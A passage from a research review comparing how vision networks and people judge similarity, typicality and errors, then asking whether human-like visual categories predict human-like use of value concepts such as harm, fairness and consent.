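Fitting the teacher to human judgements was clearly important for making the student's similarities more human-like. The researchers found the 200 pairs of pictures on which a student of the human-fitted teacher and a student of the ordinary teacher disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures in each pair were. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the first student's similarities and −0.12 with the second's. But the instructions told people to ignore superficial visual features, which favoured the first student because it was trained on similarity of meaning. People might have answered differently if asked simply how alike the pictures looked.

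This is evidence that the students' similarity judgements are closer to people's. It doesn't show that the students extend categories as people do, since two observers can agree that a lizard is more like a dog than like a fern and still disagree about which blurred pictures show lizards. The AligNet team didn't measure error consistency, although the method would be easy to test on the 2021 Tübingen images.

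Other work on human similarity judgments also concentrates on performance. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes gLocal, an earlier transformation that was constrained to keep each picture's nearest neighbours the same, because simpler transformations made networks worse at other tasks. With this constraint, performance stayed the same or improved slightly. The paper also describes experiments in which networks fine-tuned on human similarity judgments became better at counting objects, finding a particular object in other pictures and marking out objects in a scene.

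### Why very unhuman networks can also learn quickly

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, used 491 networks and more than 425,000 human similarity judgments to test whether networks with more human-like similarity learn better from few examples. The most human-like networks did learn best, but the least human-like ones did better than those in between.

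Their theory predicts this U shape. It describes a teacher who tells a student where a new object belongs by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the wolf or to the tortoise?" If the two represent similarity in the same way, each answer gives the student one bit of information. Now suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers would be the opposite in the student's representation. The information that gets through per answer is

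$$C = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

and the student needs about $1/C$ times as many answers. If 10% of the answers are reversed, that is 1.9 times as many, and if 30% are reversed, more than 8 times. At 50% the answers are worthless, because the student can't tell anything from them. But at 90% the student again needs only 1.9 times as many, since a student who knows that most answers are reversed can turn them all around.

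Sucholutsky and Griffiths found a similar pattern in accuracy on unfamiliar images. The table compares the five networks that agreed most with people, the five closest to the average and the five that agreed least.

| Test images | Most human-like | Average | Least human-like |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys, statues and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
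| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The U shape in the theory doesn't match the one in the data as closely as it seems to. In the theory, the low point is at 50% agreement, where the student's similarities are unrelated to the teacher's. The theory therefore predicts that a network whose similarities are unrelated to people's would be the worst learner, and that an unhuman network would have to reverse human similarity systematically to learn well. In the data, however, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured distance from the average network, which needn't be at 50% agreement.

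The BEiT family of networks agreed very little with people but still learned well from few examples. A classifier can learn quickly from any representation that keeps categories well apart, even if people would arrange them differently. This may be a simpler explanation than reversed answers.

The study is also correlational. After Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, a network's squared distance from average human-likeness had correlations of only 0.15 to 0.24 with accuracy on the three sets in the table. This correction does not rule out other causes. For instance, networks trained on a larger image collection tended to be both more human-like and better at learning from few examples, so the extra images could have produced both. The relationship was also weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least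 like the pictures that people had compared.

The study shows that a network doesn't have to be human-like to generalise well. It scored only accuracy, so it didn't test whether the human-like networks made human-like errors.

### Training networks to look where people look

A network can also be human-like by using the same parts of a picture as people do. Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used data from an online game in which people marked the regions they thought were important for recognising an object. The game had produced maps of these regions for nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures. People mostly marked parts of the face for animals, and for tools they marked the useful part, such as the blade of a shovel.

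Fel and colleagues calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would change a network's output. They correlated the resulting map with the human one and divided the result by the correlation between people. The best of 84 networks scored 38%. Part of any such score arises because objects are usually in the middle of the picture. A single map, the average of all the human maps, scored at least as well as half of the networks when it was used for every picture.

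Their training method, the neural harmonizer, adds the difference between the two maps to the usual penalty for wrong labels:

$$L = L_{label} + \lambda\sum_i \left\lVert z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(h))^+ \right\rVert$$

Here $g$ is the network's map and $h$ is the human one. $P_i$ blurs and shrinks both maps to size $i$, so the comparison covers rough location as well as details. The function $z$ puts the maps on the same scale, and the plus sign keeps only regions of above-average importance. The full formula also includes a standard penalty on large weights.

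Harmonizing raised a vision transformer's score from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 4 percentage points. Two CNNs also improved on both measures, and a third became more human-like but gained almost no accuracy.

This is an intervention, so it gives better evidence about causes than a comparison of existing networks. But Fel and colleagues compared the harmonized networks with networks trained only on labels, so the maps may have helped either because they came from people or because they marked which pixels belonged to the object. Outlines drawn by a program that separates objects from backgrounds might do the same. Training networks on those outlines, or on the average human map, would test this. The experiment also used only ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it doesn't show whether harmonized networks classify unfamiliar images better.

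Some evidence suggests that such networks behave more like people in a new task. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures in which only part of the important region was visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether the picture contained an animal. People's accuracy rose as more of the region appeared, and the harmonized transformer followed this curve more closely than the ordinary one, without being trained to do so. However, the comparison used average accuracy at each level of visibility, so it can't show whether people and the network failed on the same pictures.

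### Have more accurate networks become less human-like?

Among the 84 networks, the match with human maps got worse as accuracy improved. The most accurate network, with 85.8% on ImageNet, scored only 22% on this match, about the same as a BagNet with 63% accuracy.

The same research group later found this pattern in the brain as well, as the title of *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) suggests. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) summarise the results in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. More accurate networks were better at predicting the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex until accuracy on ImageNet reached about 70%, after which they were worse. A second set of recordings gave a similar result. A 2023 network that surpassed human accuracy predicted the neurons' activity no better than a small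 network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues also report that harmonized networks predicted these neurons better and were fooled by adversarial changes in a more human-like way. The researchers think the most accurate networks use strategies that differ from those of primates, such as relying on backgrounds or even watermarks. But they couldn't link the decline to any particular feature of the networks, as neither size, design nor training data explained why some of the more accurate ones predicted the neurons better than others.

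To compute brain scores, researchers predict a neuron's responses by first fitting a new combination of the network's features to some of the recordings. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that such a flexible fit can hide real differences between two systems, as can averaging over many images or a large part of the brain. Human-likeness also has several components, and a network can do well on one and badly on another, so *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) separately measures agreement on image regions, on broad similarity and on fine visual similarity.

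Results on other measures are mixed. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and stronger alteration of the training images all made transformers' judgments of distorted pictures less like people's. Yet the Tübingen experiments had found that some networks trained on more data made more human-like errors.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how 45 models, including recent multimodal ones, group the parts of a picture. Thirty-four were more accurate than people. Of these, 30 were less consistent with people's errors than people were with each other, typically reaching about 78% of the human level of consistency. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the human level, so high accuracy doesn't rule out human-like errors. SigLIP, the kind of model that AligNet uses as its teacher, was more accurate than people but shared little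 of their error pattern. The test didn't involve naming objects, but this result is a good reason to measure the errors of models trained with SigLIP as the teacher.

A network can also improve in both ways without any human judgments. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) trained the early layers of a network without labels, as a model of the first visual areas of the brain, and then trained a classifier on top. The network was much less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs than one trained entirely on labels. But on the 2021 Tübingen images, it was more accurate and more consistent with people's errors than every network of the same design it was compared with.

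### Separating typicality from similarity

Typicality depends on how the members of a category relate to one another and to the category as a whole. AligNet mainly changed the relations between categories. The table gives the rank correlation between the students' similarities and people's ratings of pairs of pictures. The control students learned from the teacher that was never fitted to human answers.

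| Student | Various objects, control | Various objects, AligNet | Within a category, control | Within a category, AligNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vision transformer | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DINOv2 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| SigLIP | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The human answers made a large difference when the pictures showed various kinds of object, but little when they all showed a single kind, such as fruit or furniture. This makes sense because most of the answers compared unrelated things. If the pictures show a robin, a penguin and a lorry, everyone picks the lorry as the odd one out, and the answer doesn't show that the robin is the more typical bird. AligNet's gains in accuracy are therefore weak evidence about typicality.

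Similarity also changes with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that no fixed set of distances can capture similarity. A penguin may seem close to a robin among birds but closer to a seal among polar animals. People rating typicality are told the category, which fixes part of the context that an ordinary odd-one-out question leaves open.

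To isolate typicality, researchers could fine-tune copies of one network on the same pictures with the same correct labels, and add something different for each copy:

- human typicality ratings;
- the same ratings, shuffled among pictures of the same category;
- typicality scores from another network;
- human similarity judgments about pictures of the same category;
- nothing.

The shuffled ratings would show whether any extra numbers help, and the other network's scores would provide equally detailed information that doesn't come from people. The similarity judgments would show whether typicality adds anything beyond general similarity. Researchers would then test all the copies on unusual category members and distorted pictures, measuring their accuracy and how closely their errors matched people's. They would need to compare copies at similar accuracy, because error consistency depends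 on accuracy.

The choice of categories would matter because, in many categories, the most typical members are also the most similar to the rest. For those categories, training a network on typicality ratings would have nearly the same effect as training it on similarity judgments. Bananas would be more useful, because people seem to rate how typical a banana is by comparing it with an ideal banana instead of a usual one.

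## Do human-like visual categories predict human-like use of value concepts?

Human-like visual categories are so far only weak evidence that a system will use value concepts such as "harm", "fair" and "consent" as people do. Experiments suggest that a program learns people's values more easily if its judgments of which actions are similar match people's. But those experiments used written descriptions of actions, and a program could do well on these without grouping pictures as people do, or vice versa.

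The question matters most for cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose two systems both judge familiar cases correctly, calling theft harmful and taking turns fair, but only the first groups pictures much as people do. Both must then decide whether a patient who signed a form while half asleep consented to an operation. If the first agrees with people more often over many such cases, and not just because it is more capable in general, then its visual categories were a useful clue to its value concepts.

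### Moral prototypes

The main reason to expect a link is that both tasks extend a category from known cases to new ones. Churchland (1998), in *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues*, modelled moral judgment on a small network that recognised faces. Training had divided the network's representation space into regions for faces and non-faces, then for male and female faces, with a typical point, or prototype, for each person it was trained to recognise. Churchland proposed that the brain divides actions in the same way, first into morally significant and insignificant ones, then into bad and praiseworthy ones, then into kinds such as lying, stealing and betraying. On this account, people judge a new situation by the prototype closest to it. If it is close to two, they feel torn, as when someone wonders whether to tell a friend about a hurtful remark.

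This was a conjecture, and Churchland didn't train a network on moral cases. But it predicts that a learner with too narrow a set of examples ends up with distorted categories, a failure familiar from image recognition.

Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, describe a single prototype for all immoral acts, in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. Their first example is a sentence with a made-up verb, "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers judge that the man did something wrong without knowing what gishing is. Schein and Gray conclude that people compare acts with this prototype. The better an act fits, the more immoral it seems, much as a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin.

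But people who share this template can still disagree about cases because they differ over, for example, whether animals, future generations, the environment or a person's soul can be victims. According to Schein and Gray, people mostly agree about murder and abuse, where the harm is obvious, and disagree about prostitution, immigration and taxation. So even if moral concepts have prototypes, two systems could agree on every typical harm and still disagree about unusual ones.

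McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, agree that people judge actions by the same general process that they use to categorise objects, but doubt that the categories have stable prototypes. They cite an experiment in which people were quicker to confirm that basketballs float after reading about someone using a basketball when a boat sank. The context had made the ball's buoyancy relevant. Similarly, people may judge the same deaths differently when they are described as a "massacre of innocent civilians" rather than "collateral damage". A fixed set of similarities between actions would not capture these shifts.

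A shared process would also be a limited reason to expect transfer. The same process might classify birds and judge fairness but need quite different information for each, and someone who is excellent at identifying birds can be a poor judge of fairness.

### Learning what people think of an action

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) directly tested the link between similarity and values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". Twenty people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on each of ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty. Another 200 people rated the similarity of pairs of actions, together covering all 1,225 possible pairs.

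Wynn and colleagues then obtained similarities for the same pairs from twenty language models. They measured how human-like each model was by the rank correlation between its similarities and people's. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4 the highest, so none of the models came close to matching people.

A simple learning program used the similarities of one model at a time to predict how people would rate an action:

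$$\hat{y} = K_*^\top K^{-1} y$$

Here $y$ contains the ratings the program has received, $K$ the similarities among the rated actions, and $K_*$ the similarities between those actions and the new one. Suppose stealing a quarter is rated 10, buying a coffee is rated 80, and the two have a similarity of 0, so $K^{-1}$ has no effect. The program must now predict a rating for refusing to pay a taxi driver. If the model gives this action a similarity of 0.8 to stealing and 0.2 to buying coffee, the prediction is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 80 = 24$. If the model reverses these similarities, perhaps because both descriptions mention paying, the prediction is 66.

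The program learned from 25 of the 50 actions over 1,000 turns. On each turn it chose one of ten actions and received roughly the human rating for it. It then had to choose among the other 25 actions without further feedback. The table shows the correlation between a model's human-likeness and the average rating of the new actions the program chose. The last column counts only the similarities between a learned action and a new one.

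| Quality | All similarities | Learned and new actions only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.06 |

More human-like similarities were associated with better choices for everything except difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues think depends too much on each person's own abilities. The higher figures in the last column fit their mathematical analysis, in which errors in $K_*$ do more damage than errors in $K$. In their simulation, a program with similarities very unlike those of humans did worse than one that ignored similarity.

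Correlations between models could have other causes, but Wynn and colleagues also intervened by blending each model's similarities with the human ones. The program's choices improved for every model. As a control, they based similarity on the length of the description. With human similarities, the program's choices among the new actions averaged 71 for morality, and about 18 in 1,000 fell below 50. With length, the average was 52, and 438 in 1,000 fell below 50. Length is a weak control, though, because it has nothing to do with what an action is.

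The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Many are below 0.0001, which is too small for correlations this low across only 20 models. The calculation presumably counted repeated runs of the same model as separate data points.

A bigger problem for this question is that people were rating the similarity of actions, not of images. Stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver look nothing alike. They are similar because both deprive someone of money they own or are owed, and a person who notices this has already noticed most of what makes them wrong. People's ratings therefore probably contained part of the value judgment that the program had to learn. This makes the result plausible, but the result doesn't show that knowing how people compare robins, penguins and lorries would help with the same task.

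Wynn and colleagues also let nine large language models choose actions themselves. Most averaged less than one bad choice and none averaged more than three, so their scores varied little, and human-likeness had a correlation of only 0.10 with the ratings of the chosen actions. One of the nine was GPT-4, whose similarity ratings matched people's only loosely. Wynn and colleagues suggest that these models did well because their developers had trained them extensively on human preferences. If so, a system can learn the clear moral cases without judging similarity in a very human-like way, but the test was too easy to show how such a system would handle strange cases.

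### Misreading what someone wants

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. Their earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), gives the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane without realising it. An observer who assumes the pedestrian knows about the lane might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

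The experiment used three simple mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. A simulated walker preferred pink but didn't know that some walls had gaps. In one maze, the walker could reach the pink goal without using a gap, and went there. In the other two, the only way to the pink goal was through a gap, so the walker went to the yellow one. A standard program for inferring goals from behaviour assumed that the walker knew about the gaps, and inferred with high confidence that it preferred yellow.

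A second program considered the walker's preference $R$ together with $M$, the maze as the walker understood it. It gave each combination a score:

$$\text{score}(R,M) = P(\text{path}\mid R,M)\times P(R,M)$$

The first factor is how likely the observed path is given the combination, and the second is how likely the combination was before the path was observed. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the probability of each combination.

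Suppose a walker makes the choice that fits their preference and beliefs 90% of the time, and all combinations of preference and beliefs are equally likely beforehand. If we assume the walker knows about the gaps, a preference for pink requires two mistakes and has a likelihood of $0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.009$. A preference for yellow requires one mistake and has a likelihood of 0.081, so yellow gets a probability of 90%. If the walker may have missed the gaps, a preference for pink requires no mistakes and has a likelihood of $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so pink gets 82% overall.

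The second program did infer the right preference in the experiment, and so did 70 of 100 people who watched the same paths. At least 98 of the 100 were right in each of three easier scenarios.

This shows how an observer can get someone's values wrong by misjudging how that person understands the situation. But the program started with the information that gaps were what a walker might miss, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless such features. Missing a gap in a wall is also more like not knowing a fact than like having a different idea of fairness.

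Even if shared concepts are necessary for shared values, having the concepts is only limited evidence of having the values. A system that can't tell a bike lane from a pavement will probably misjudge what cyclists and pedestrians owe each other, but a system that can tell them apart may also misjudge it.

### Cases without an answer key

Experimenters who blur a photograph of a dog already know that it shows a dog, so they can score every answer. Nobody can look up whether a new kind of contract is fair, and informed people may keep disagreeing about it. Researchers can still measure how often a system agrees with people, but they have to decide which people. Wynn and colleagues averaged the ratings of English-speaking internet users in the United States, and they warn that these ratings don't represent everyone's values.

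Value concepts also often depend on things that can't be seen. A surgeon and an attacker may both cut someone with a knife. A signature looks the same whether the signer understood the document or was under threat. A system could match human judgments of visual similarity perfectly without having learned anything about these differences, because people don't need to consider them when comparing what pictures show.

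People also change their value judgments in response to reasons. Churchland describes moral argument as an attempt to make someone see a case as more like one prototype than another. In a dispute about abortion, one side may compare an early fetus to a cluster of cells and the other to a tiny person, even if they agree on all the biological facts. By contrast, someone who mistakes a blurred cat for a dog is wrong about a fact.

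People can't always give reasons for their moral judgments, which makes the contrast less sharp. McHugh and colleagues discuss moral dumbfounding, in which people insist that a harmless taboo act is wrong but can't say why. They note that people have similar trouble explaining why an imaginary creature is or isn't a cat. Schein and Gray reply that people do see harm in these acts. Whoever is right, a system that copied people's first reactions would still miss how people revise them after a good objection.

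### No vehicles in the park

Even for a concrete word like "vehicle", how typical an example is doesn't always determine whether a rule using the word should apply to it. In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the rule plainly covers an ordinary car, while bicycles and roller skates are open to debate. Fuller asked about a working truck from the Second World War that some citizens want to put on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but keeping it out may not serve the rule's purpose.

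In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) asked people which of ten things are vehicles. Most said yes to a bicycle, an airplane and a golf cart. Another group had to work out the meaning of a made-up word, "ailac", from sentences and word lists in which it had replaced "vehicle". Most said a car is an ailac, but only about half said a bus is, and they generally rejected bicycles, airplanes and golf carts.

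To find out why, Tobia had 82 other people rate the extent to which each thing was prototypically a vehicle and technically a vehicle. Across the ten things, ordinary yes-or-no judgments had a correlation of 0.99 with the "technically" ratings but only 0.72 with the "prototypically" ratings. Judgments about ailacs had a correlation of 0.72 with the "technically" ratings and 0.93 with the "prototypically" ratings. Learning from common usage had taught people what a typical vehicle is like but left them with a poor idea of where the category ends.

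Ten items are few for a correlation, but Tobia found similar disagreements with 25 items and among 96 American judges. The same happened with nine other terms, including "weapon" and "food". So a system might match people's typicality ratings and still draw the boundary of "harm" differently. That seems at least as likely for "harm" as for "vehicle", since people have no technical definition of harm to rely on.

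Legal scholars disagree about what follows for the law. Lee and Mouritsen, who had recommended studying word usage in this way, reply in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021) that Tobia misstates their views. Gries still favours a prototype-based account of ordinary meaning in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation* (2026).

Fuller's truck adds the problem that knowing what counts as a vehicle doesn't settle who has broken the rule. *Rule is a dual character concept* (da Franca Couto Fernandes de Almeida, Struchiner and Hannikainen, 2023) reports that when someone breaks the text of a rule but isn't to blame, only about half of people say the rule was violated. A system could agree with people about which things are vehicles and still disagree with them about whether an ambulance breaks the rule by driving into the park to save someone's life.

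### Applying the visual methods to values

The experiments on distorted images are more useful here as a model for tests than as evidence about values. The difference between people and CNNs wasn't apparent on ordinary photographs, but it appeared when researchers added noise or gave an image of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. In value judgments, as in photographs, cues usually occur together, so a test made up of ordinary cases won't show which of them a system uses.

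Of the 50 action descriptions in Wynn and colleagues' list, 23 begin with "Refuse" or "Demand", and many of these describe unreasonable behaviour, such as refusing a brother a birthday present because he ate the last candy bar. A system could get many of them right from the first word alone. To test whether it does, researchers could write cases in which the wording and the act conflict. For example, refusing to sell a gun to a child sounds unkind but is right, and handing a drunk man his car keys sounds helpful but is dangerous. Like the image of a cat with elephant skin, such cases would show which cue the system follows.

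Other lessons carry over with some changes. Researchers should compare a system's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, and have everyone judge the same cases. Error consistency needs a right answer for each item, but the original form of Cohen's kappa doesn't, because it compares the two observers' answers directly. Where people disagree, a system should match the spread of their answers. Varying the wording of each question would also help researchers avoid mistaking a misunderstanding of the instructions for a different idea of fairness.

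Finding out whether human-like visual categories predict human-like use of value concepts would require testing the same systems on both. Wynn and colleagues used no pictures, and the AligNet study, which trained networks on human similarity judgments, tested only vision. Comparing many existing models on both kinds of test would be a start, but more capable models would probably do better on both, which could produce a correlation even if the two abilities weren't linked.

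In a controlled experiment, researchers would start with four copies of one model that handles images and text. They would train the first on human judgments of how similar pictures are, and the second on equally detailed judgments from a network that had never been fitted to human answers, as in the AligNet control. They would train the third on human judgments of how similar actions are and give the fourth no extra training. After checking that all four did about equally well on familiar moral cases, they would test them on unusual ones, some as pictures and some as text, that people from several countries had also judged.

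If the first copy agreed with people more than the second did, even on the written cases, human-like visual categories would have carried over to values. If it agreed more only on the pictures, that would more likely be because it was better at recognising what was happening in them. Wynn and colleagues' results predict that the third copy should improve, so it would show whether the test was sensitive enough. If the third copy improved and the first didn't, similarity between actions would matter for values but similarity between pictures would not, at least for that model.
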